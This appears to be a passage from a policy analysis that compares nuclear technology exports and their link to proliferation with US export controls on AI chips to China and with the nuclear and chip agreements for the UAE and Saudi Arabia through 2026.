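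A cruder comparison, limited to countries that tried to build a bomb, is less favourable to Kroenig. Miller counts 17 countries as having pursued one since 1954, and ten of them are on Kroenig's list of recipients of sensitive aid. Four of those ten built a bomb (China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea), as did three of the other seven (France, India and South Africa). The success rates are 40 percent with sensitive aid and 43 percent without it. This count does not refute Kroenig, because it ignores how industrialised each country was and when its help arrived. Egypt's help came in 1980, after it had given up most of its interest in a bomb. But it does mean that the evidence for a large effect among countries already trying depends heavily on his adjustments.

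The result also depends on how a researcher defines sensitive aid, and India is hard to classify. Kroenig's definition leaves out research reactors like CIRUS, so in his data India built its bomb without sensitive aid. Miller classes India as a country with a nuclear power programme, although no power station contributed to its first explosive.

| Country | Sensitive aid by 2000, according to Kroenig | Power reactor built or under construction during the weapons programme, according to Miller | Built a bomb |
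|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No |
| Libya | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea | No | Yes | No |

Kroenig's article did not test whether ordinary reactors and training have their own effect. Miller lists Kroenig's later book among several works that found a surprisingly weak link between nuclear energy and the bomb, though he adds that most of them addressed the question only in passing.

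### Miller on power stations

Miller asked whether countries running or building a power reactor are more likely to seek a bomb. He left out research reactors and agreements that did not lead to a power reactor. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements on nuclear power but had not begun to build a power reactor by 2003.

Miller's data cover 1954 to 2000. He published the yearly chances, and the numbers of programmes in this table follow from them.

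| Country-years | Number | Weapons programmes begun | Yearly chance (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17 |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51 |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20 |

Countries with a working power reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme. But if reactors under construction count too, countries with power programmes were about 2.5 times as likely to start one. The difference comes from three weapons programmes that began while a reactor was still unfinished. One was probably Iran's, although it began during the war with Iraq, after work on the Bushehr reactor had stopped. When Miller leaves Iran out, the link is no longer close to statistical significance.

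Over forty years, a yearly chance of 0.51 percent adds up to about 18 percent, and a yearly chance of 0.20 percent to about 8 percent. If power programmes caused the whole of that gap, the *d* of a power programme would be roughly 11 percentage points, far above the one point at which the seller in the earlier example should refuse.

Miller does not think the gap is real, because countries that build power stations tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier for them to build anyway. He ran nine versions of his calculation, combining three measures of power programmes with three sets of adjustments. Power programmes went with a lower chance of seeking a bomb in seven versions, and the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine. In the version most like the raw comparison, but adjusted for income and industry, a power programme raised the odds of seeking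 a bomb by 40 percent, while industry multiplied them by about seven.

Miller admits that about fifteen programmes are too few to detect a small effect. A standard calculation from the raw counts gives a 95 percent range for the risk ratio of about 0.8 to about 8, which is consistent with anything from a slight benefit to a great deal of harm. He replies that if there were a strong effect and the sample were simply too small to confirm it, most of his estimates should have been large and positive, but most were small and negative. This is a good argument against the view that power stations usually lead to bombs, but a weaker one against the view that they raise a small risk by half, which would still matter to a careful seller.

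Among countries that tried to build a bomb, those with a power programme were not clearly more likely to succeed. Four of nine countries with one got the bomb, against three of eight without. These figures depend a good deal on how North Korea is counted. An American-led consortium began building power reactors there in 2002, under a deal to freeze the country's plutonium programme, but stopped a year later, so Miller counts North Korea among the countries without a power programme. Moving it to the other group would make the success rates 50 percent with a power programme and 29 percent without. Using one of the lists other scholars have made of countries that sought a bomb, and leaving North Korea where it was, Miller found that countries without power programmes succeeded slightly more often, 60 percent of the time against 50.

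### Why a power programme may hold a country back

Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes one politically harder to build, and that the two effects roughly cancel out.

A power programme attracts attention because foreign companies supply it, inspectors visit it, and satellites can see the reactors. To test whether this makes a secret weapons programme easier to discover, Miller used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking a bomb. American analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of the assessments of countries with power reactors, finished or not, and in 52 percent of the others. But they were hardly more accurate about the countries with reactors, because they overestimated those countries' weapons programmes 48 percent of the time, against 15 percent for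 the others. The government also chose which assessments to declassify, and it may have held back some of its worst failures.

The CIA made the opposite mistake about Iraq after the country lost its French reactor. In 1983 the agency found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" there and thought a bomb would depend on Iraq's getting another large reactor from abroad. Iraq was already working on enrichment, which did not need one.

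Countries with power programmes also had more to lose. Among countries seeking a bomb, those with power programmes were under American nuclear sanctions in 29 percent of country-years, against 9 percent for those without. In 1977, Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands about the island's nuclear work. Most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear power would soon produce half its electricity and Washington controlled the fuel.

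Sweden's civilian programme also ended up restraining its military one. In the late 1940s the Swedish government planned to generate electricity and make plutonium for weapons in the same reactors. But the heavy water for these reactors came from the United States, which did not want Sweden to have a bomb. A reprocessing plant would not have paid for itself in civilian use until 1975. By 1963 nuclear energy officials had decided that reactors running on enriched uranium made better financial sense. That fuel also had to come from the United States, and it came with inspections. American officials had subsidised such fuel expecting dependent customers to accept their conditions, and Sweden did.

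They were wrong about some customers. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all built bombs while they had power programmes. The United States never threatened sanctions against France, and when it wanted something else from India and Pakistan, it waived the sanctions it had placed on them. South African leaders believed the sanctions against them, which were partly a response to apartheid, would stay even if they gave up the bomb. Miller concludes that the restraint depends on the threat of costly penalties. Supplying a reactor therefore gives the supplier's government influence that it may later decide not to use.

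Fear that the bomb would spread thus helped limit its spread, and Miller calls that fear "a self-defeating prophecy". He wants the United States to sell more reactors abroad to gain influence, and to stop asking buyers for the "Gold Standard" promise, since they can go to Russia instead. This advice is almost the opposite of Fuhrmann's. Both may be partly right, because the restraints Miller describes should work best on large programmes. A country that has received only training and a small research reactor attracts less attention and loses little if its supplier leaves.

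The past may also be a poor guide now that the United States sells fewer reactors abroad. American companies had won export orders for four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017. Miller expects that Washington could use trade, finance and military aid to replace the influence it has lost. Some other scholars argue that competition still leads suppliers to weaken their conditions of sale.

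Miller's measure also leaves out countries that stop just short of a bomb. By one count, 21 countries have developed fuel-cycle plants without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had power programmes. Miller accepts that this outcome is imperfect but points out that such countries cannot start a nuclear war. The wars over Iran, which had no known bomb, have since made that less reassuring.

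### Who got the aid

*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) uses the same 2,000 agreements to examine which countries suppliers preferred to help. Fuhrmann found that governments favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favoured other democracies. He found very little evidence that concern about proliferation decided who got help. In his later book, he adds that suppliers hoped for better access to oil, as France did in Iraq.

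Kroenig's data on sensitive aid also supported strategic motives but not economic ones. The wish for money may explain why a government sells at all but not why it sells to one country rather than another, because a company that needs orders will take them from almost anyone. The finding could therefore be consistent with the West German sale to Brazil, in which jobs and a struggling reactor industry mattered so much.

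Suppliers may often have dealt with a risky buyer by adding conditions instead of refusing to sell, so Fuhrmann's finding about restraint does not prove that they thought the danger small. A list of agreements does not record this kind of caution, because it counts strict and loose agreements alike. The Ford and Carter administrations argued with Iran for four years over who would control its used fuel, but such a list would show only that no agreement was signed.

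Even so, their preferences did not direct aid to the safest buyers. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier faces a threat, and Fuhrmann found that aid is most dangerous when it goes to countries that face one. Preferring democracies did not help either, since in Kroenig's data more democratic countries were slightly more likely to get the bomb. Allies were a safer choice. Kroenig estimated that a defence pact with a nuclear power cut a country's chance of getting its own bomb by about 80 percent, though with so few cases the estimate barely reached statistical significance. A government that sold reactors mainly to protected allies could reasonably have thought *d* was low. That reasoning does not justify France's sale to Israel, which had no such pact, or Canada's sale to India, which had refused to join either side in the Cold War.

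## American AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

Most of the nuclear sellers in the earlier cases supplied allies or countries that shared an enemy with them. China is the main military rival of the United States, yet since 2025 the American government has agreed to let Chinese companies buy AI chips that it had banned. Officials gave a reason at each step, and for one chip the reason changed within four months.

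### The controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), arguing that China used such chips to produce weapons, make faster and more accurate military decisions, and commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, said his "north star" was to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services.

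The administration also tried to stop China from making equivalent chips. Exporters needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that could print circuits of about 16 nanometres or finer, and the bureau would normally refuse one if a Chinese company owned the factory. Americans needed a licence to give such factories any help.

Nvidia responded by designing chips that came as close as possible to the American limits, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, an April 2025 Reuters report by Nellis and Freifeld. Two of them, the A800 and the H800, stayed within the 2022 limits because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the versions Nvidia sold elsewhere. In October 2023 the bureau stopped using that speed as a test and introduced a limit on performance density, roughly the computing power packed into a given area of chip. The new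 rules covered both chips, as ABC 17 News reported.

The bureau explained the 2023 changes in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). It wanted to close loopholes and named military uses of AI such as electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. Companies based in China now needed a licence even when they bought through a foreign branch. The bureau also asked the public about the risks of renting out computing power over a network, but did not restrict such renting for another three years.

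These controls cost American companies sales, so they are better evidence of real concern than a speech. But the losses were limited. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said her department was also "minimizing any unintended impact on trade flows", and Nvidia still earned $17 billion from China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, according to Capital Brief.

### The H20 and the 15 percent payment

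Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rules. It did much less arithmetic per second than the company's best chips, but it exchanged data very quickly with its memory and with other chips. That speed made it good at inference, or running a finished model to answer users' requests. Chinese companies ordered many H20s in early 2025, when demand for cheap models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek was growing fast.

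On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. The government was concerned that buyers would use the chips in supercomputers, which it had restricted since 2022. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that this was already happening. It said Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach of existing controls". Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue.

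By July the administration had decided to let the sales resume. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software written for them. He called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he did not want Huawei to set the world's standard, according to Fortune (2025). The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reported that Lutnick also linked the sales to negotiations over rare earths, metals for which American industry depends on China.

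On 11 August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. He had asked for 20 percent, but Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, negotiated the share down, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025). AMD agreed to the same share. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" but said he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something" for permission to sell it, according to AFP's *Trump says Nvidia to give US cut of China chip sales* (2025).

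The payment is hard to explain if the chip was as harmless as Trump said. It also did nothing to reduce the risk that the chips would be used in supercomputers, the reason for the ban four months earlier. At the rate of sales before the ban, the payment would have brought in about $690 million a quarter. That is tiny compared with the federal budget, so access to rare earths was probably worth more to the administration than the money.

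Officials disagreed about the danger. One told Reuters anonymously that H20 sales did not compromise national security, while the Financial Times reported that some national security officials were considering resigning over Trump's signals about selling advanced technology to China. A researcher quoted by The Sun instead criticized the deal for giving the government "an incentive to control things, to then extract a payment". If governments often imposed controls for that reason, an export ban would be weaker evidence that they feared the product.

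### The H200 rule

In December 2025, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell line, which Chinese companies still could not buy. But it had more than six times the H20's total processing performance, so it was far better suited to the supercomputers that had worried officials in April.

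The rule putting this into effect appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to export such chips to China, but it would now consider them case by case if the exporter met several conditions.

| Condition | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Processing performance and memory bandwidth below fixed limits | China getting the newest chips |
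| An independent American laboratory tests samples in the United States before export | Exporters shipping stronger chips than they declared |
| No delay to American orders, and no loss of factory capacity for American customers | Shortages in the United States |
| Shipments of the product to China and Macau of no more than half the number shipped to American customers | China acquiring more of these chips than the United States has |
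| No prohibited military uses or users | Direct use by the Chinese military |
| The buyer screens its customers, and the exporter lists remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries | Forbidden users reaching the chips over a network |

The laboratory can confirm how powerful a chip is but not who will use it after delivery. The rule relies mostly on the buyer to check that by screening its customers.

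The bureau's stated aim had also changed. In 2022 it had stressed keeping chips from the Chinese military. In 2026 it wrote that the conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States. The military exclusions remained, but the two aims justify different policies. If officials mainly fear losing a race in AI, they can accept sales as long as the United States stays ahead, but a US lead does little to address fears about what the Chinese military could do with a given amount of computing power.

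The government charged a 25 percent tariff on the H200 instead of taking a share of Nvidia's revenue. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they had to enter the United States for testing, so customs could tax them as imports. This was probably legally safer, because the American Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) had described the 15 percent arrangement as potentially unconstitutional.

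### What happened to the licensed chips

The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). But on 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who now ran the bureau, told a congressional committee that the number shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

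Beijing was holding up the trade because it did not want China to depend more on American technology. That month Chinese officials told companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for inference. The first deliveries under Beijing's import licences came in August. Companies had to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland.

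By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an exporter with a licence could send chips there while Beijing decided whether to let them into the mainland.

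The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that revenue had covered the whole stockpile, each H200 would have cost $4,000. Chinese companies had recently ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, at a list price of over $11,000 each. Few H200s had shipped before July, so earlier sales cannot explain the gap. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the estimate was too high.

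On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Trump and Xi had evidently not settled how many chips Beijing would let in. Their governments had negotiated the licensing arrangement, but either could stop the trade on its own, and Beijing limited it more than Washington did. Blackwell chips stayed off the list after the summit, although Trump had suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a weaker version. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad.

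H200s were still expensive in China after the approvals. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, before the sales became legal. Sellers asked more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, which no ordinary Chinese company could legally import.

### Smuggled and rented chips

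Some chips reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced his decision on the H200, the US Justice Department said that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s. Selling under a licence with conditions is different from smuggling under false shipping labels, but the government was prosecuting people for selling China a chip that the president was about to let others sell there.

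It is hard to tell from sales records where chips end up. In the quarter Nvidia reported in August 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion of its revenue, up 80 percent. According to Fortune (2025), the company said that it almost always shipped these goods elsewhere, and that American customers accounted for 99 percent of its revenue from controlled data-centre chips billed in Singapore. Those customers may have data centres in many countries.

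A Chinese company could legally rent chips instead of smuggling them. The bureau advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia and sold their capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

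The rules for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad had become unclear. In January 2025 the 2023 licence requirement for companies based in China was moved into a new worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule. That May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the new system, and exporters asked whether the old requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, but allowed legitimate operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice. The guidance left a larger gap open, since a data centre owned by a non-Chinese company could still rent computing power to Chinese customers.

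The government closed much of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if the data centre's owner starts renting to such companies later.

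"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance in one data centre or in several that work together. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Meta used more than twenty times that much computing power to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Chinese customers can therefore still rent enough for ordinary business use or small experiments, but probably not enough to train a leading model in one place. They might divide the work among unconnected data centres, but that would slow training badly.

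Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Because of the risk of diversion, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for buyers based in the United States. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories such as TSMC's. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so companies may challenge them.

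### Who wrote the November rule

In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered the bureau to issue it. The release also refers to "super intelligence" chips. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that Trump had ordered agencies in September to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so it is not a sign that officials had become more worried about AI.

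The statement about who wrote the rule is much more revealing, because the bureau normally drafts chip rules itself and then sends them to the State Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council for comment. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on technology and security at the State Department, called the reversal of that process "unprecedented" and concluded that Commerce had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to publish. The week before, Bessent had said that the Treasury and other agencies had pressed for action on Megaspeed and chip exports for months, and that Commerce had stood in the way.

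McGuire inferred Commerce's motives from the press release, and other reporting complicates his account. Shortly before the rule came out, The Information reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that the department was completing it and might use it to answer its critics. Commerce may have objected to particular terms or to the timing, or it may have accepted the rule once it saw that it would lose.

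The dispute is a reason not to treat the American government as a single seller with one view of the risk. In Canada in the 1950s and West Germany in the 1970s, officials who wanted the sale prevailed over those who worried about nuclear weapons. In Washington in November 2026, the more cautious officials won, and they included Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had defended the H20 sales a year earlier. His two positions are compatible, because he could think it useful to sell China older chips under licence and for a fee, and still object when Chinese companies rented the newest ones without a licence.

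### The arguments for and against selling

Huang has long argued that export controls encourage China to develop its own chips and shut American companies out of the market. Lutnick's argument about the technology stack is that Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will find it expensive to switch. On this view, every H200 sold takes an order away from Huawei. Kress told investors in August 2025 that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy".

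Nvidia would profit from sales whether or not this theory was right. The administration stood to gain fees, tariffs and access to rare earths, and Lutnick's department exists partly to help American business. These interests gave them all a reason to make the argument even if they doubted it, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Beijing's behaviour gives the theory some support. Chinese companies were eager to buy H200s, but officials restricted imports because they feared the dependence on American technology that Lutnick wanted to create. The same restrictions weaken the case for selling, because a government that recognises this risk can limit imports and keep building its own industry. China had already done so by the time the first H200s arrived, and James thought it was too late for Nvidia to win the market back.

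Huang could answer that Beijing learned from the controls of 2022 and 2023 not to rely on American suppliers, much as France's refusal to deliver uranium helped Iran justify making its own. That is plausible, but China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before 2022, so it is hard to say how much the controls added to that effort. Four years after the controls began, Chinese chips still could not do everything the H200 could. The controls on factory equipment may be part of the reason.

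Sellers also argue that the chips they offer are behind the best American ones. Calling the H20 fourth-best, as Lutnick did, makes the sale sound safe, but it is more useful to compare a chip with what the Chinese buyer could otherwise get than with what Americans can buy. By that standard the H200 was a large improvement, judging by prices on the unofficial market.

Enough older chips can also match the computing power of fewer, faster ones. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so the 10,000 that several Chinese companies received could repeat Meta's training of its largest Llama 3.1 model in about four months. A company that used its full American allowance of 100,000 could do it in about two weeks, if it could link them all efficiently. This would not be enough to match leading developers, who now use far more computing power than Meta did in 2024. But it would be enough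 to train capable models and run many copies of them, including for the military planning that the bureau warned about in 2022.

The critics generally have less money at stake. They include the Biden officials who designed the controls, the Institute for Progress, and some national security officials in Trump's administration. Former officials may want to defend a policy they helped make. American AI companies would also benefit from a ban, which would leave them more chips to buy and hold back their Chinese competitors.

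The critics' weakest point is enforcement. Every tightening has followed a workaround, from the A800 to rented data centres in South-East Asia, and a strict ban on sales would push more buyers towards smugglers. Supporters of the controls can reply that smuggling and renting are slower and more expensive than buying openly. A smuggled Blackwell server costs more than three times as much as an H200 server, which is some evidence that the controls still make the best chips scarce in China.

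## Reactors and AI chips for the Gulf states

While officials in Washington argued over how many chips China should have, they were also negotiating with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The United States has agreed to supply both countries with two dual-use exports, nuclear technology and AI chips, on terms that do not match. In 2009 the Emirates accepted stricter limits on enrichment and reprocessing than any previous American partner, and in July 2026 they got easier access to American chips than any other country in the Middle East. Saudi Arabia held out for softer nuclear terms and got them, but it still needs licences for the best chips.

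### The Emirati promise

In March 2008 the Emirati government announced that it wanted nuclear power and would buy fuel abroad instead of making its own. The Bush administration signed a 123 agreement with it in January 2009, and the Obama administration then revised the text. Congressional staff told Arms Control Today that the most notable change was a new Article 7, which made the Emirati policy a legal obligation. The agreement took effect on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009).

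Article 7 of the nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and the Emirates bars the Emirates from having any plant on their territory for enrichment, reprocessing, producing heavy water or making plutonium fuel. In his letter to Congress, published with the agreement in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), Obama wrote that no American partner had previously accepted such an obligation in an agreement of this type.

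Several other terms deal with problems that earlier sellers ran into. The United States may supply only low-enriched fuel, apart from small samples. The Emirates had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States licensed any exports. This extra agreement with the IAEA lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work. If the IAEA stops inspecting, American inspectors can take over. The Emirates may send used fuel to Britain or France for reprocessing, but the plutonium cannot come back without American consent. In exceptional circumstances, the United States can require the Emirates to send plutonium or enriched uranium out of the country.

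If the Emirates break the main terms, the United States can stop supplies, end the agreement on 90 days' notice and demand its goods back, though it must pay a fair price for them. The right to demand goods back is more useful for fresh fuel than for a reactor, which would be hard to ship home after years of operation. A hostile new government could refuse to return anything, as could have happened with American fuel in Iran, but it would have no plant for extracting the plutonium.

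Article 7 covers plants from any seller, although critics in 2009 said the restriction did not apply to other suppliers, such as France. Only the United States has the right to enforce it, and Washington could recover only what it had supplied or what the Emirates had made with those supplies.

Ten days after the agreement took effect, the Emirates chose a South Korean group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast west of Abu Dhabi. American companies lost the main contract, but the Korean design was derived from an American one, so they still supplied parts and services, and the project needed American export approvals. Those approvals gave Washington much more influence over the plant than it would have had if the Emirates had chosen a Russian design. The last of the four reactors began commercial operation in 2024, and together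 they produce about a quarter of the country's electricity.

Barakah shows that a country can run a large nuclear industry without making its own fuel. It is weaker evidence that American pressure can persuade a reluctant buyer, because the Emirates had announced their policy of not making fuel before Washington made it binding. In return, the United States also promised them terms no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If it later allowed a neighbour to enrich uranium, the Emirates could ask for the same.

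### What Saudi Arabia obtained

For more than a decade, Saudi Arabia refused to make the promise the Emirates had made. Its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said in 2019 that the kingdom wanted "the full cycle", including enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. The United States did not require the promise from every country, and its agreement with Vietnam came into force without it in 2014. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that American negotiators insisted on it from Saudi Arabia and Jordan because they thought the Middle East more dangerous.

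Saudi Arabia was a particular worry because its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said on American television in March 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Few buyers have said so openly under what conditions they would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Biden administration continued talks on nuclear cooperation anyway, partly because Saudi Arabia had made such cooperation a condition for recognising Israel, according to Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*.

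The US and Saudi energy ministers signed an agreement in July 2026. It does not require Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment or reprocessing, or to adopt the Additional Protocol, which 144 states have ratified. The administration sent the terms to Congress on 24 August, and the Arms Control Association (2026) then described what they include instead. The two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If they then agree to go ahead, enrichment may begin at up to 5 percent. A further study could raise the limit to 20 percent, and enriching to that level takes most of the work needed to reach bomb-grade.

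IAEA inspectors will have extra powers, including visits at 24 hours' notice, but apparently only at sites where Saudi Arabia is cooperating with the United States. The ordinary safeguards that treaty members accept will cover its declared nuclear material elsewhere. This leaves a gap that the Additional Protocol was meant to fill, since a government planning a secret enrichment plant would be unlikely to include it among the cooperative sites.

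Some terms are in two confidential letters. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it after ten years, alone or with another supplier. According to other reports, the United States might build and run a "black box" enrichment plant whose machines Saudi staff could not see. The Arms Control Association doubts that this would keep the technology secret, and notes that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down.

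Supporters have some good answers. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, notes that only two of the 26 American nuclear agreements now in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet the "Gold Standard". The enrichment study may also postpone enrichment indefinitely. Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, said there was no near-term reason for it, since the Saudis "don't even have a nuclear reactor yet". But if nobody expects Saudi Arabia to need enrichment, it is hard to see why Washington included a path to it in the agreement, unless the Saudis would not sign without one.

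### Would Russia or China have sold instead?

The administration's defenders argue that refusing Saudi Arabia would only hand the business to Russia or China, which ask for fewer assurances. This is plausible for reactors, since Saudi Arabia has invited bids for its first two from Russia's Rosatom, the China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and KEPCO.

The claim that Russia or China would step in as supplier is much less plausible for enrichment than for reactors. Both already had nuclear arrangements with Saudi Arabia, and neither had supplied it with enrichment technology. Both also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines make the Additional Protocol or a comparable regional arrangement a condition of such sales, though they are not binding. Rosatom also makes money by selling fuel for the whole life of a reactor, so it has little reason to help a customer make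 its own. The threat of a Russian or Chinese reactor may therefore have won Saudi Arabia a concession on a technology that neither rival was offering.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents the deal as a source of exports, jobs, influence and security. Reported side terms would favour American suppliers. So *G*, the gain in the earlier inequality, was large.

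Marco Rubio's change of position is also some evidence about *d*, the officials' estimate of the danger. As a senator, he wrote a bill with a Democratic colleague that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. As secretary of state, he recommended an agreement that required neither, although the crown prince had not withdrawn his threat. Rubio could argue that American bombing had made an Iranian bomb less likely, and therefore a Saudi one too. But he was also now responsible for relations with Saudi Arabia, and a senator can demand strict terms without negotiating them. He seems to have changed his priorities more than his estimate of the danger.

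The written proliferation assessment does little to settle the matter. Its public version acknowledged "concerning public statements" by the crown prince, but set them against Saudi Arabia's repeated commitments to peaceful use. It also noted that the kingdom lacked comprehensive controls on exports of dual-use goods. Trump had by then formally determined that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk. The day after announcing the agreement, he said it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia's joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reported that Saudi Arabia had not responded to the demand.

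Members of both parties objected. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, said that a president "waging war to prevent nuclear proliferation" should not contribute to it for profit, according to WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*. But to block the agreement, Congress would have had to pass a resolution with enough votes to override a veto. In early December 2026, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* expected the agreement to take effect that month, though the Democrats, who had won both chambers in November, could still obstruct it. The Emirates may now ask for looser terms too, which could undo the clearest success of the strict approach.

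### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States began controlling chip exports to the Gulf as part of its effort to keep the chips from China. From 2023 exporters needed licences to ship them to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups.

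Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could go on buying freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Most other countries, including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could each import 790 million units of processing performance by the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200s. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allowance. Small orders did not count towards the allowance.

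Companies could get larger allowances if they protected their data centres against intruders and hackers, screened staff, limited their dependence on Chinese suppliers and reported regularly to the American government. An approved American cloud company could put up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one country in the middle group. An approved local company could reach roughly 320,000 H100-class chips in one country by the end of 2027. The rule also required licences to export the weights, or adjustable numbers, of the most powerful unpublished models.

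Like the nuclear system, the rule gave more technology to buyers who accepted more supervision. It angered many friendly governments that were placed in the second group, and Nvidia opposed it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it argued would stifle innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries.

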